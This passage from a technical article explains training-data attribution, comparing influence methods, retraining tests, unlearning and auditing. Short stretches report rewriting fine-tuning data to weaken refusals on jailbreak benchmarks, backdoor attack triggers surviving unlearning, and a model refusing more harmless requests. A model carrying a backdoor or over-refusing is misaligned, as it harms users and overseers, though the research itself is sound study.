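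This correction suits only tests of average contribution, because in a test of run-specific contribution the method must predict the seed's effect too. Vary and colleagues also count differences between scores from different training runs as noise. For a method like MAGIC, some of those differences may correctly reflect that an example mattered more in one run than in another.

Pairing the seeds also reduces noise. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 with 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. For each seed, one run used all the data and 50 runs each left out one example, and all 51 shared the same starting weights and batches. The researchers averaged the measured effects over seeds, so the target was still the average contribution. In the half-step version of the two-weight model, an unpaired test would need seven times as many runs to measure A's average contribution as precisely.

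Scores from LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses gradients, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects in the *LoRIF* test. That is moderate, but better than the chance-level results in the *dattri* benchmark. Less noise in the measured effects probably explains part of the difference, though the models and methods also differed.

Some evaluations instead reward scores that stay the same from seed to seed. *f-INE* (2025) shows that existing influence scores change with the seed. In one case, the same training example gets a high score if it appears early in training and a much lower one if it appears late. The paper presents the greater consistency of its own scores as an advantage. Consistency is an advantage when measuring average contribution, although consistent scores can still be wrong, as Grad-Cos was in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. When measuring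 run-specific contribution, however, a consistency test can penalise correct scores, because an example's contribution to a run may depend on when it appeared in that run.

### Recovering data that the model needed

Searches for relevant documents usually take it for granted that the relevant documents taught the model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this by retraining before they tested any attribution method:

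1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filtered out the training sentences that had it.
2. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on the filtered text, both from scratch.
3. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
4. They scored a sample of five million sentences at the first model's final weights and counted how many of the top ten for each question had the property.

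Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. To score a training sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC that doesn't re-estimate the curvature. The table gives percentages for their largest grammar model, which was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

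| Construction | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

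K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. But at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and for a model trained on Wikipedia, only 26% did.

Filtering also had much less effect on facts. Among the 601 facts with enough support in the first corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. The filtered model lost 52 facts that the full model got right, but it gained 30 that the full model got wrong. On Wikipedia, it lost 261 and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" incorrectly when asked about other capitals.

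Chance is another possible explanation, because the two models saw their data in different orders. If chance alone produced the 30 gains and was equally likely to produce losses, it would also account for about 30 of the 52 losses. The attribution methods would then have been used to trace losses that, in more than half the cases, the filtered sentences had not caused.

### What the recovery test measures

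Comparing the two models measures the combined contribution of all the removed sentences. The models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, so the comparison comes closest to estimating the contribution averaged over data orders, with only one order for each model. The last step judges a method by whether its top sentences belong to the removed group, but doesn't measure how much any one of them contributed.

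A perfectly data-faithful method could therefore do badly. If thousands of sentences contain "himself", removing one of them may change nothing, just as removing one copy of A changed nothing in the two-weight model. A method can also do well without access to the model. BM25, the word-matching formula, filled its top ten with the right kind of sentence for every reflexive question, while K-FAC scored 30.3%. BM25 also equalled the best method on the "Which girls ran?" questions but did worse than the best one elsewhere.

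The filters also made mistakes. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 candidate sentences by hand, the filter for "Which girls ran?" had found only 62% of the sentences it should have, and 62% of those it found were right. Some sentences that the test counted as errors must therefore have had the property.

Many of the other unexpected sentences had part of the property. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could provide some support. For "anymore", a sentence might contain only a negation, or only a word of the same type. For facts, K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia broke down differently:

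- 66% of the sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.
- 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method divides every gradient by its length, which probably gives a single name more weight in a very short text.
- Some repeated the relation with a different answer, or with no name at all, as in "capital of".

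Sindlinger and colleagues consider most of the unexpected grammar sentences indirectly relevant. This is plausible, because a model could learn much about "himself" from other sentences in which the pronoun matches the subject. But they did not retrain without these sentences, so we don't know whether the sentences contributed to the model's output or merely resembled the question. If they did contribute, the methods lost points on the test for correct attributions.

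### Known origin and effect under removal

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured relevance and effect separately on the same data. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it added a "shortcut", a misleading correlation that a model might learn to rely on.

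The researchers scored the tasks with influence functions, removed some of them and retrained the model from scratch. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Removing the highest-scored 5% of tasks lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random sets. Removing the lowest-scored 5% raised it by 0.003.

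Bouadi and colleagues define the effect as an average over seeds and match the seeds of the runs they compare, so their target is a group's average contribution. They kept the number of training steps the same. Each task appeared 24 times on average in training on all 5,000, and each remaining task appeared about 25 times after they removed 5%. The test therefore measures the effect of replacing the removed tasks with more repetitions of the remaining ones.

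The result is reasonable evidence that the top-scored tasks contributed more than most, but it doesn't test the order of tasks within the top group. The paper also reports a spread for random removal but not for the 0.013. Removing the top 10% had no larger effect than removing the top 5% (0.012, against 0.004 for random tasks), so the second 5% either mattered little or overlapped with the first.

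A task's origin is distinct from its effect. To explain the model's behaviour on data with shortcuts, Bouadi and colleagues checked how many of the top-scored tasks had shortcuts. They then compared removing the top-scored shortcut tasks with removing random shortcut tasks.

| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to their share of all tasks | Extra fall in ROC-AUC from removing top-scored rather than random shortcut tasks |
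|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| Influence functions | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TRAK | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn was better at finding tasks with the right origin, while influence functions were better at finding tasks whose removal mattered. This can happen because many shortcut tasks may teach the same thing, so a method can find more of them without finding the ones the model depends on.

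The difference between 0.030 and 0.023 is small and was reported without a margin of error, so the reversal is only suggestive. Influence functions had a clearer lead in the general removal test. Removing the 10% of tasks they scored highest worsened performance by 0.008 more than removing a random 10%, compared with 0.002 for TracIn. The final-checkpoint method did better than the multi-checkpoint one on this test of contribution, so access to more of a run's history does not guarantee a better estimate of what happened in it.

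### Rewriting an example instead of removing it

Engineers often want to use influential examples to change a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this during fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. Both use influence functions to select the 2.5% of examples that most encourage or discourage a behaviour. One method then doubles the weight of these examples in training or sets it to zero, while the other keeps their instructions and rewrites their responses.

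The main behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, doubling or deleting the selected examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and weighting the examples differently did not help. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and much more than rewriting random examples did.

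A second experiment was about refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher means safer. The selected examples are those that encourage refusal, according to their influence scores.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
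| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the selected examples lowered both scores slightly, though it should have made the model safer. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random examples. For rewriting, selection clearly helped in two of the four comparisons, made a small difference in a third, and hardly mattered in the fourth, where the rewritten responses discouraged refusal on WildJailbreak. The most successful rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

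Only the changes in weight test the scores. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order, so deletion measured the group's run-specific contribution to fine-tuning. The poor results are evidence that the scores were not data-faithful for these runs, though there are milder explanations. The scores described the probability of certain responses, while the tests counted refusals, and a small change in probability may not change the count. The experiments don't show whether the scores were model-faithful, because nobody continued training from the fine-tuned model.

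Rewriting a response removes one training example and adds another. The influence score describes the old response, but most of the effect may come from the new one. Luo and colleagues say rewriting should not be read as a test of the influence prediction. When they recalculated the scores with the new responses, many examples switched from discouraging the behaviour to encouraging it.

The two-weight model shows how much the two effects can differ. If its weights start at $(2, 1)$, training on example A doesn't change them, and A's contribution and sensitivity are both 0. But if we change A's target from 2 to 5, training moves the first weight to 5 and the prediction rises from 3 to 6.

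The rewriting results support the claim that influence functions can find instructions where a new response will have a large effect. To see what distinguished these examples, Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's internal state marked a question as unanswerable. Rewriting those weakened the behaviour about as much as rewriting the examples chosen by influence, but strengthened it much less, probably because many of them already had a response that declined to answer. The influence scores seem to have picked out questions on the right subject whose responses still left room for change. That is useful for editing data, but it doesn't confirm the scores' estimates of how the original examples affected the model.

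### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Checking a score by retraining takes a lot of compute, so people may instead trust a score when several methods agree on it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods drew on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words.

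Methods that used the same source agreed much more than methods that used different ones. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy was 0.5, and accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods used the same source. When the sources differed, it exceeded 0.65 only for embeddings and shared words. These patterns were similar across model families and sizes.

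Even agreement within a source depends on the measure. Influence functions and gradient similarity each predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher, yet their full rankings hardly correlated on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the two methods keep much of the same information about which document matters more. But their test fits a separate weight for each test input, and this weight can be negative. An accuracy of 0.75 can therefore mean that the two methods put three quarters of the pairs in the same order or in opposite orders. If the direction varied between inputs, the average correlation could be near zero while the accuracy stayed high.

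The study did not compare any scores with the results of retraining or further training, so it measures agreement between methods, not faithfulness. Methods that share a source can share its errors. In the two-weight model's run from $(0, 0)$, gradient similarity and the damped influence function both give A a score of 0 at the final weights. They agree and are right about sensitivity, but neither shows that the prediction would be 1 instead of 3 if A had been left out of training.

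Disagreement between methods is no better a guide than agreement, because the methods may estimate different quantities. For the same run, MAGIC correctly estimates that removing A would lower the prediction by 2. Gradient similarity gives A a different score, but neither method is wrong about the quantity it estimates. Two methods can also disagree about individual examples and still do about equally well on a test. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC on only 16 questions per construction. One had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, yet the share of its top ten sentences that had the property was never more than 6 percentage points below the best.

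Agreement between two methods would be stronger evidence if they had the same target but different sources of error. For example, an unrolled estimate relies on a linear approximation, while retraining with the same seed and data order does not. If both methods find the same effect for an example, the approximation probably did not cause it. Two final-checkpoint methods that use the same gradients don't provide this check, even if their rankings match closely.

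## When an attribution can be trusted, and for what

An attribution score can be accurate and still be used to answer the wrong question. Two general arguments are meant to settle in advance which scores count as explanations, one in favour of scores computed from the final weights and one against them. Each argument holds for only one of the two questions a score might be used to answer.

### The argument from the model

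1. A training-data attribution explains the behaviour of a trained model.
2. The final weights fix that behaviour.
3. Two models with the same weights behave alike, so they need the same explanation.
4. An attribution should therefore depend only on the final weights, and the history of training is irrelevant.

The problem is that the first premise can be read in two ways. Explaining why a model answers "Sydney" can mean describing how the answer would change if the model trained on certain pages now, or how the model came to give that answer.

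On the first reading, the argument holds, because the two-weight model's runs from $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ end at the same weights, so any further training affects them in the same way. On the second reading, step 3 fails, because leaving A out of training would have lowered the prediction by 2 in the run from $(0, 0)$ and raised it by 1 in the run from $(3, 0)$.

Even for questions about further training, the effect also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the optimizer, so "only on the final weights" is slightly too strong. Two models with the same weights but different stored averages in Adam will take different next steps.

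The argument also holds only if "model" means the weights and not just the outputs, because models with the same outputs can differ in their sensitivity to training. For example, a model that predicts $u \times v \times x$ gives the same outputs with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ as with $u = v = \sqrt2$. But a small training step on an example with $x = 1$ moves the prediction in proportion to $u^2 + v^2$, which is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

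### The argument from training

1. Naming a training example as a cause of a behaviour means claiming that training without it would have led to different behaviour.
2. Whether this is true depends on where training started and what else the model learned from.
3. Runs for which the answer differs can end at the same weights.
4. So nothing computed from the final weights can support naming an example as a cause.

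This argument is right about the origin of a behaviour, with two reservations. The first premise implies that neither of two exact copies is a cause, which is why some people prefer to divide credit between them. The conclusion also moves from the claim that the final weights do not determine the answer to the stronger claim that they cannot support one.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn this label, but a model trained without the photograph would not call that cat a chair. If a finished model does, that is good evidence that the photograph contributed. The final weights alone are not enough to conclude this, because we also need to know how other models behave.

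The argument fails for further training. "Training on this page now would make the answer 'Sydney' more likely" is also a causal claim about training data, but someone can test it by training copies of the finished model, without knowing anything about how the model was made.

### What each use requires

The table assumes that the score is an accurate estimate of the quantity in the second column.

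| Use | Quantity needed | Inference it supports | Inference it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of more fine-tuning | Sensitivity | Leaving this example out of the next short round will make refusals rarer | The model learned to refuse from this example |
| Finding the source of a harmful behaviour | Run-specific contribution of a group | Without these documents, this run would not have produced the behaviour | Further training without these documents will remove the behaviour |
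| Removing data on request | Contribution of the whole group, over all seeds | Models trained without this person's data would give much the same answer | The model learned nothing from this person's data |
| Paying data owners | Contribution or a share of credit, depending on the agreement | Without this owner's texts, the model would be this much worse at a task | The owner should receive the same percentage of revenue |
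| Explaining how an ability arose | Contribution at each stage of training | Removing this data from this stretch would have delayed the ability | The ability came from the data in this stretch |

People also want to know other things. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and then surveyed 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred attribution to groups of examples over single ones. They also treat finding the effect of removing an example as a separate task from finding the effect of giving it more weight.

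They are separate in practice too. When the two-weight model trains on A, B, A and B with a step size of 1, its first weight ends at $4w - 2w^2$, where $w$ is A's importance weight. Removing A ($w = 0$) and doubling its importance weight ($w = 2$) both change the first weight from 2 to 0. Luo and colleagues saw something similar in a language model, which became less safe both when they doubled the examples that encouraged refusal and when they deleted them.

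### More fine-tuning and harmful behaviour

A model that has not yet seen the data can be used to predict the effect of fine-tuning on it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed TRAK scores for Wikipedia text on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on that text. The LDS was 0.182 with the original weights and 0.161 with the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring 60% of examples worked about equally well with either set of scores, and better than fine-tuning on a random selection.

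If the further training in the definition of sensitivity is the whole of fine-tuning, then the original model's sensitivity to an example is the example's contribution to fine-tuning, averaged over data orders. The same number can therefore be used to predict that contribution before fine-tuning or to describe it afterwards. It doesn't cover anything GPT-2 learned in pretraining.

Finding the source of a harmful behaviour and repairing the model are different tasks. In the run from $(0, 0)$, example A accounts for 2 of the final prediction of 3, yet further training without A changes nothing. A developer who has found the documents behind a harmful behaviour can leave them out of the next model's training data, but needs some other way to change the current model. For the next model, the documents' average contribution across training runs matters more than their contribution to the run that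 produced the behaviour.

### Removing data on request

Someone who asks a company to delete their data from a model usually wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on that data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of exact unlearning, which requires the resulting model to have the same distribution as models retrained without the "forget set", the data to be deleted. The definition does not require the model to match what the original run would have produced without that data.

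Many unlearning methods simply raise the loss on the forget set, without knowing where to stop. A retrained model may still do well on some of those examples because it learned from similar ones. Georgiev and colleagues use attribution to predict the stopping point:

1. Train models on many random subsets of the data, and fit a linear formula that gives each example's effect $\beta_i(x)$ on the output for input $x$.
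2. Subtract the effects of the forget set $F$ from the current model's output $f(x)$, giving the target $h(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$.
3. Fine-tune the current model to match these targets on the forget set and on a small sample of the remaining data.

On two photo datasets, this brought the outputs closer to those of retrained models than earlier methods did. When Georgiev and colleagues used the outputs of real retrained models as targets, step 3 took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while partial retraining needed over 60% to do as well on the forget set.

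These figures leave out step 1, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time computation. For that step, they tried between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. Using TRAK scores instead took about a thousandth of the compute but gave worse unlearning. Counting only each example's effect on itself worked for random forget sets but not for sets of related examples, which one person's data is likely to be.

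The two-weight model shows why a test must compare whole distributions. Every model trained on A and B predicts 3, and A adds 2 on average, so step 2 gives each model a target of 1. Retrained models also average 1, but their predictions have a standard deviation of 1 if the starting weights do. Georgiev and colleagues compared the outputs of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, which would detect such a mismatch.

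Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to reverse the effect of particular examples, as a privacy request demands. They reserve "unlearning" for the second, which is to remove a whole behaviour or concept, including what the model learned from examples that nobody listed. If a developer untrains a few dangerous documents and a hundred similar ones remain, the model may keep the dangerous knowledge. Even accurate, near-zero contribution scores for the listed documents would not show that this knowledge was gone.

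Later methods differ in which of these goals they test. *RapidUn* (2025) uses influence scores to weight the examples in unlearning. In one comparison, known attack triggers still worked 15% of the time after RapidUn and 25% of the time after gradient ascent, which raises the loss directly. This comparison measures behaviour and does not show that the model resembles a retrained one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that influence estimates in language models may describe only a linear approximation of the loss near the current weights.

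*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) trains a classifier to recognise which data owner's texts a response comes from, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the language model away from responses the classifier assigns to the forget set. For a question about an invented author, the original model's answer scored 0.9998 and a retrained model's answer scored 0.0061. A string of repeated nonsense scored 0.2824, higher than the retrained model's answer, so the method does not reward a broken model the way raising the loss does.

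But the classifier's only input is the text, so it would give the original answer the same score even if a model that had never trained on the owner's data had produced it. Lu and colleagues report that lower scores go with more unlearning, but acknowledge that they cannot directly show that their objective implies perfect unlearning.

Outside evaluators may be unable to detect even an exact deletion. If the training data contains a copy of A, retraining without A gives the same two-weight model, so no test of its outputs can confirm the deletion. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models to study whether evaluators can miss a deletion in this way. A company's record of its training data would be better evidence of deletion than the model's outputs.

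### Payments and the origins of abilities

Sensitivity is a poor basis for paying data owners. It tends to be highest for texts the model still fits badly, so an owner could raise the payment by supplying worse data.

Contribution avoids this, but the agreement must still settle how to credit duplicates and whether to pay for one run or for the average across runs. If the rankings of single documents vary between runs as much as Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found in their arithmetic experiments, payments based on one run would be close to random. Payments to large groups would probably vary less.

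To explain how an ability arose, an investigator needs scores from the period when it formed and needs to know what the model had already learned by then. In the same experiments, scores for the arithmetic phase could not explain the advantage of starting with code. The point in training when an ability appears can also be misleading. Triantafillou and colleagues mention grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after many more steps. Scores from the steps just before the improvement would miss the earlier training that prepared it.

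### An auditor with open weights but no checkpoints

An outside auditor can measure sensitivity directly by downloading an open model and training copies of it further, with and without a suspect document. Released weights usually come without the optimizer's running averages, so the auditor has to restart them, and the result may differ from what the developer would get.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It trains one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on the training data. A very small training step on the output changes an example's loss by the same amount as a step of the same size on the example would change the output's loss, because both changes depend on the dot product of the same two gradients. The method therefore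 estimates sensitivity by design. The paper also reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch, which would be evidence of data faithfulness for the models it tested, though not for every model an auditor might examine.

The auditor can conclude that the released model would respond strongly to a document. This does not show that the developer trained on the document, since a model can respond just as strongly to a page that was not in its training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* assumes that outsiders have the full training set, and cites laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their data, but a summary does not contain the documents to score. To say anything firm about where a behaviour came from, the auditor needs the developer's training records, or enough compute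 and data to repeat the training. Repeating the training would still give only an average over runs unless the seed and data order are public.

### Explaining one model by means of another

If the weights are secret, an outsider can train a substitute on the same data and compute scores on that. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* studied five situations. In four of them, the outsider cannot get at the trained model's weights and knows:

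- the type of architecture, and can also query the model
- the type of architecture only
- only the model's answers to queries
- nothing about the model.

In the fifth case, the outsider knows the full design but cannot afford to train the model. The paper tested substitute models by retraining the target's design on 50 random subsets and computing the LDS of each substitute's TRAK scores. The table gives some of the results.

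| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| | ResNet-9-Deep | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | 3-million-weight GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.104 |

The paper concludes that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. The image results support this, but they also show that knowing the type of architecture may not be enough. ResNet-18 is a residual network like ResNet-9, but it did worse than a plain convolutional network with a fortieth of its weights (0.137).

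The researchers used queries to train some substitutes to imitate the target's outputs. This made the outputs more alike but barely changed the LDS. The scores depend on gradients, and models with similar outputs can have different gradients, as in the $u \times v$ model.

The LDS in this study compares a substitute's scores with new models of the target's design, so a good result supports claims about what that design tends to learn from the data. Even the best substitute does not explain the secret model itself, and the paper notes that LDS cannot show whether a substitute reproduces the attribution of one specific trained model. A data owner could use such scores to argue that models of this kind generally benefit from their texts, but not that one answer from one company's model came from a particular text.

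### When a model's outputs become its training data

In reinforcement learning, changing an early example also changes the data collected later. Replaying the recorded data with less weight on that example misses this effect.

Rege separates the two parts. Let $c$ be a possible sequence of later data, $F(c)$ the final measurement after training on it, and $\dot Q(c)$ the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes as the early example gets more weight. The example's full influence is then

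$$I = \mathbb{E}_c\big[I_{\text{replay}}(c)\big] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c)$$

The first term is the average effect with the later data fixed, and the second is the effect of getting different data.

Suppose a program makes one more choice after the early example. It chooses X or Y with equal probability, and its final score is 0.9 after X and 0.4 after Y. More weight on the early example lowers the final score at a rate of 0.05 whichever choice follows, but raises the probability of X at a rate of 0.2. Replay includes only the first effect, so it gives −0.05. The second term, which accounts for the change in probability, is $0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.10$. The full influence is therefore +0.05, and an engineer who relied on replay would remove an example that raised the expected score.

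Rege informally explains such reversals by saying that a reward of zero for a bad choice leads the program to correct itself. Under the update rule in the paper's own example, however, a reward of zero changes nothing. The arithmetic above shows that the reversal does not depend on this explanation being right.

A more detailed log would not solve the problem, because influences can differ between two environments even when every later sequence has the same probability in both and the program would respond to it in the same way. In the example, the missing number is the rate of 0.2.

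That number can be calculated if the program affects later data only through its own choices and the investigator knows how the probabilities of those choices depend on the program's state. The investigator can then weight each recorded sequence by the ratio of its probability under the changed program to its probability under the original. Reinforcement learning of a language model with fixed prompts and a fixed grader plausibly meets these conditions, although the ratios can become very uneven over long runs. If the prompts change with the model's progress by an unknown rule, Rege shows that the recorded data is not enough to calculate the number.

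Replay is more accurate with small learning rates. If no choice is close to certain, the gap between replay and the full influence shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Rege also defines an intermediate quantity, which lets the later data respond for a set number of rounds and ignores any changes in it after that.

### Models built to be attributable

Some researchers avoid estimating influence by building models that make predictions from identifiable training examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fine-tune a language model, discard its final classification step, and give its internal representations to a simpler classifier. One version finds the training texts whose representations are closest to the input's and predicts their majority label. Those texts are the explanation, which is complete if the user sees all of them.

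Accuracy was close to the original models' at detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Su and colleagues then searched for training texts whose removal would change a prediction. They always succeeded with the nearest-neighbour version, removing a median of 211 texts for toxic language. A method based on influence functions, applied to logistic regression, succeeded for 27% of the inputs. The nearest-neighbour design almost guarantees success, because removing enough neighbours with one label must eventually change the vote.

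For a nearest-neighbour classifier, sensitivity and contribution are the same. It has no training history, so deleting a text from its list has the same effect as never having included it. But this applies only to the last step, because the language model that produces the representations was trained on all the texts and, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, stays fixed when they remove some. Their explanations are faithful to the wrapper but not to the original network. A user can conclude that deleting the 211 texts from the list would change the decision, but not that the decision would have been different if the language model had never been trained on them.

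Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build attribution into a language model called PRISM. During training, PRISM learns a set of prototypes, each of which lies at the centre of a cluster of similar training contexts. For every word it predicts, it activates a few of them. The scores it gives to possible next words are an exact sum,

$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

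where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ its activation, $W$ the matrix that turns internal states into word scores, and $r$ the part of the internal state that the prototypes do not capture. On standard benchmarks, models with up to 1.6 billion weights did better than ordinary ones or scored at most 2.5 percentage points lower on average.

The sum is the model's last step, and it shows exactly how much each prototype adds to a prediction when $r$ is held fixed. Tracing a prototype to training text is less certain, because prototypes are cluster centres, not training examples, and the text near them may not be what shaped them. To score training text, Ley and colleagues use an influence function limited to the prototypes, which ignores effects through $r$ and the rest of the network. It ran 470 times as fast as EK-FAC in one test, and its rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, which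 they treat as a strong reference but "not as ground truth". Claims about what the training text contributed still need a retraining test.

### What an attribution report should state

Readers can judge what a score supports only if whoever publishes it states five facts:

- **Object:** the measurement, and whether the scores describe the final model, one training run or the learning algorithm.
- **Weights:** which checkpoints the method used, from which stage of training, and whether they belong to the model in question or to a substitute.
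- **Seeds:** how many runs or data orders the scores average over, and what stayed fixed.
- **Test:** which actual results the investigators compared the scores with, how many examples they removed at a time, and how large the margin of error was.
- **Horizon:** how many further steps the scores cover and at what learning rate, or which part of the original training. If the model generates its own data, this includes how far the later data could respond.

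An auditor investigating the "Sydney" error might write: "These scores estimate how the released weights would respond to 100 more steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, averaged over 20 data orders, with a fresh optimizer. For 50 pages removed one at a time, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the results of actual further training (95% interval 0.4 to 0.75)." A reader could then use a high score for the travel blog to predict the effect of more training on it, but would know to ask for the training records before blaming the blog for the error.
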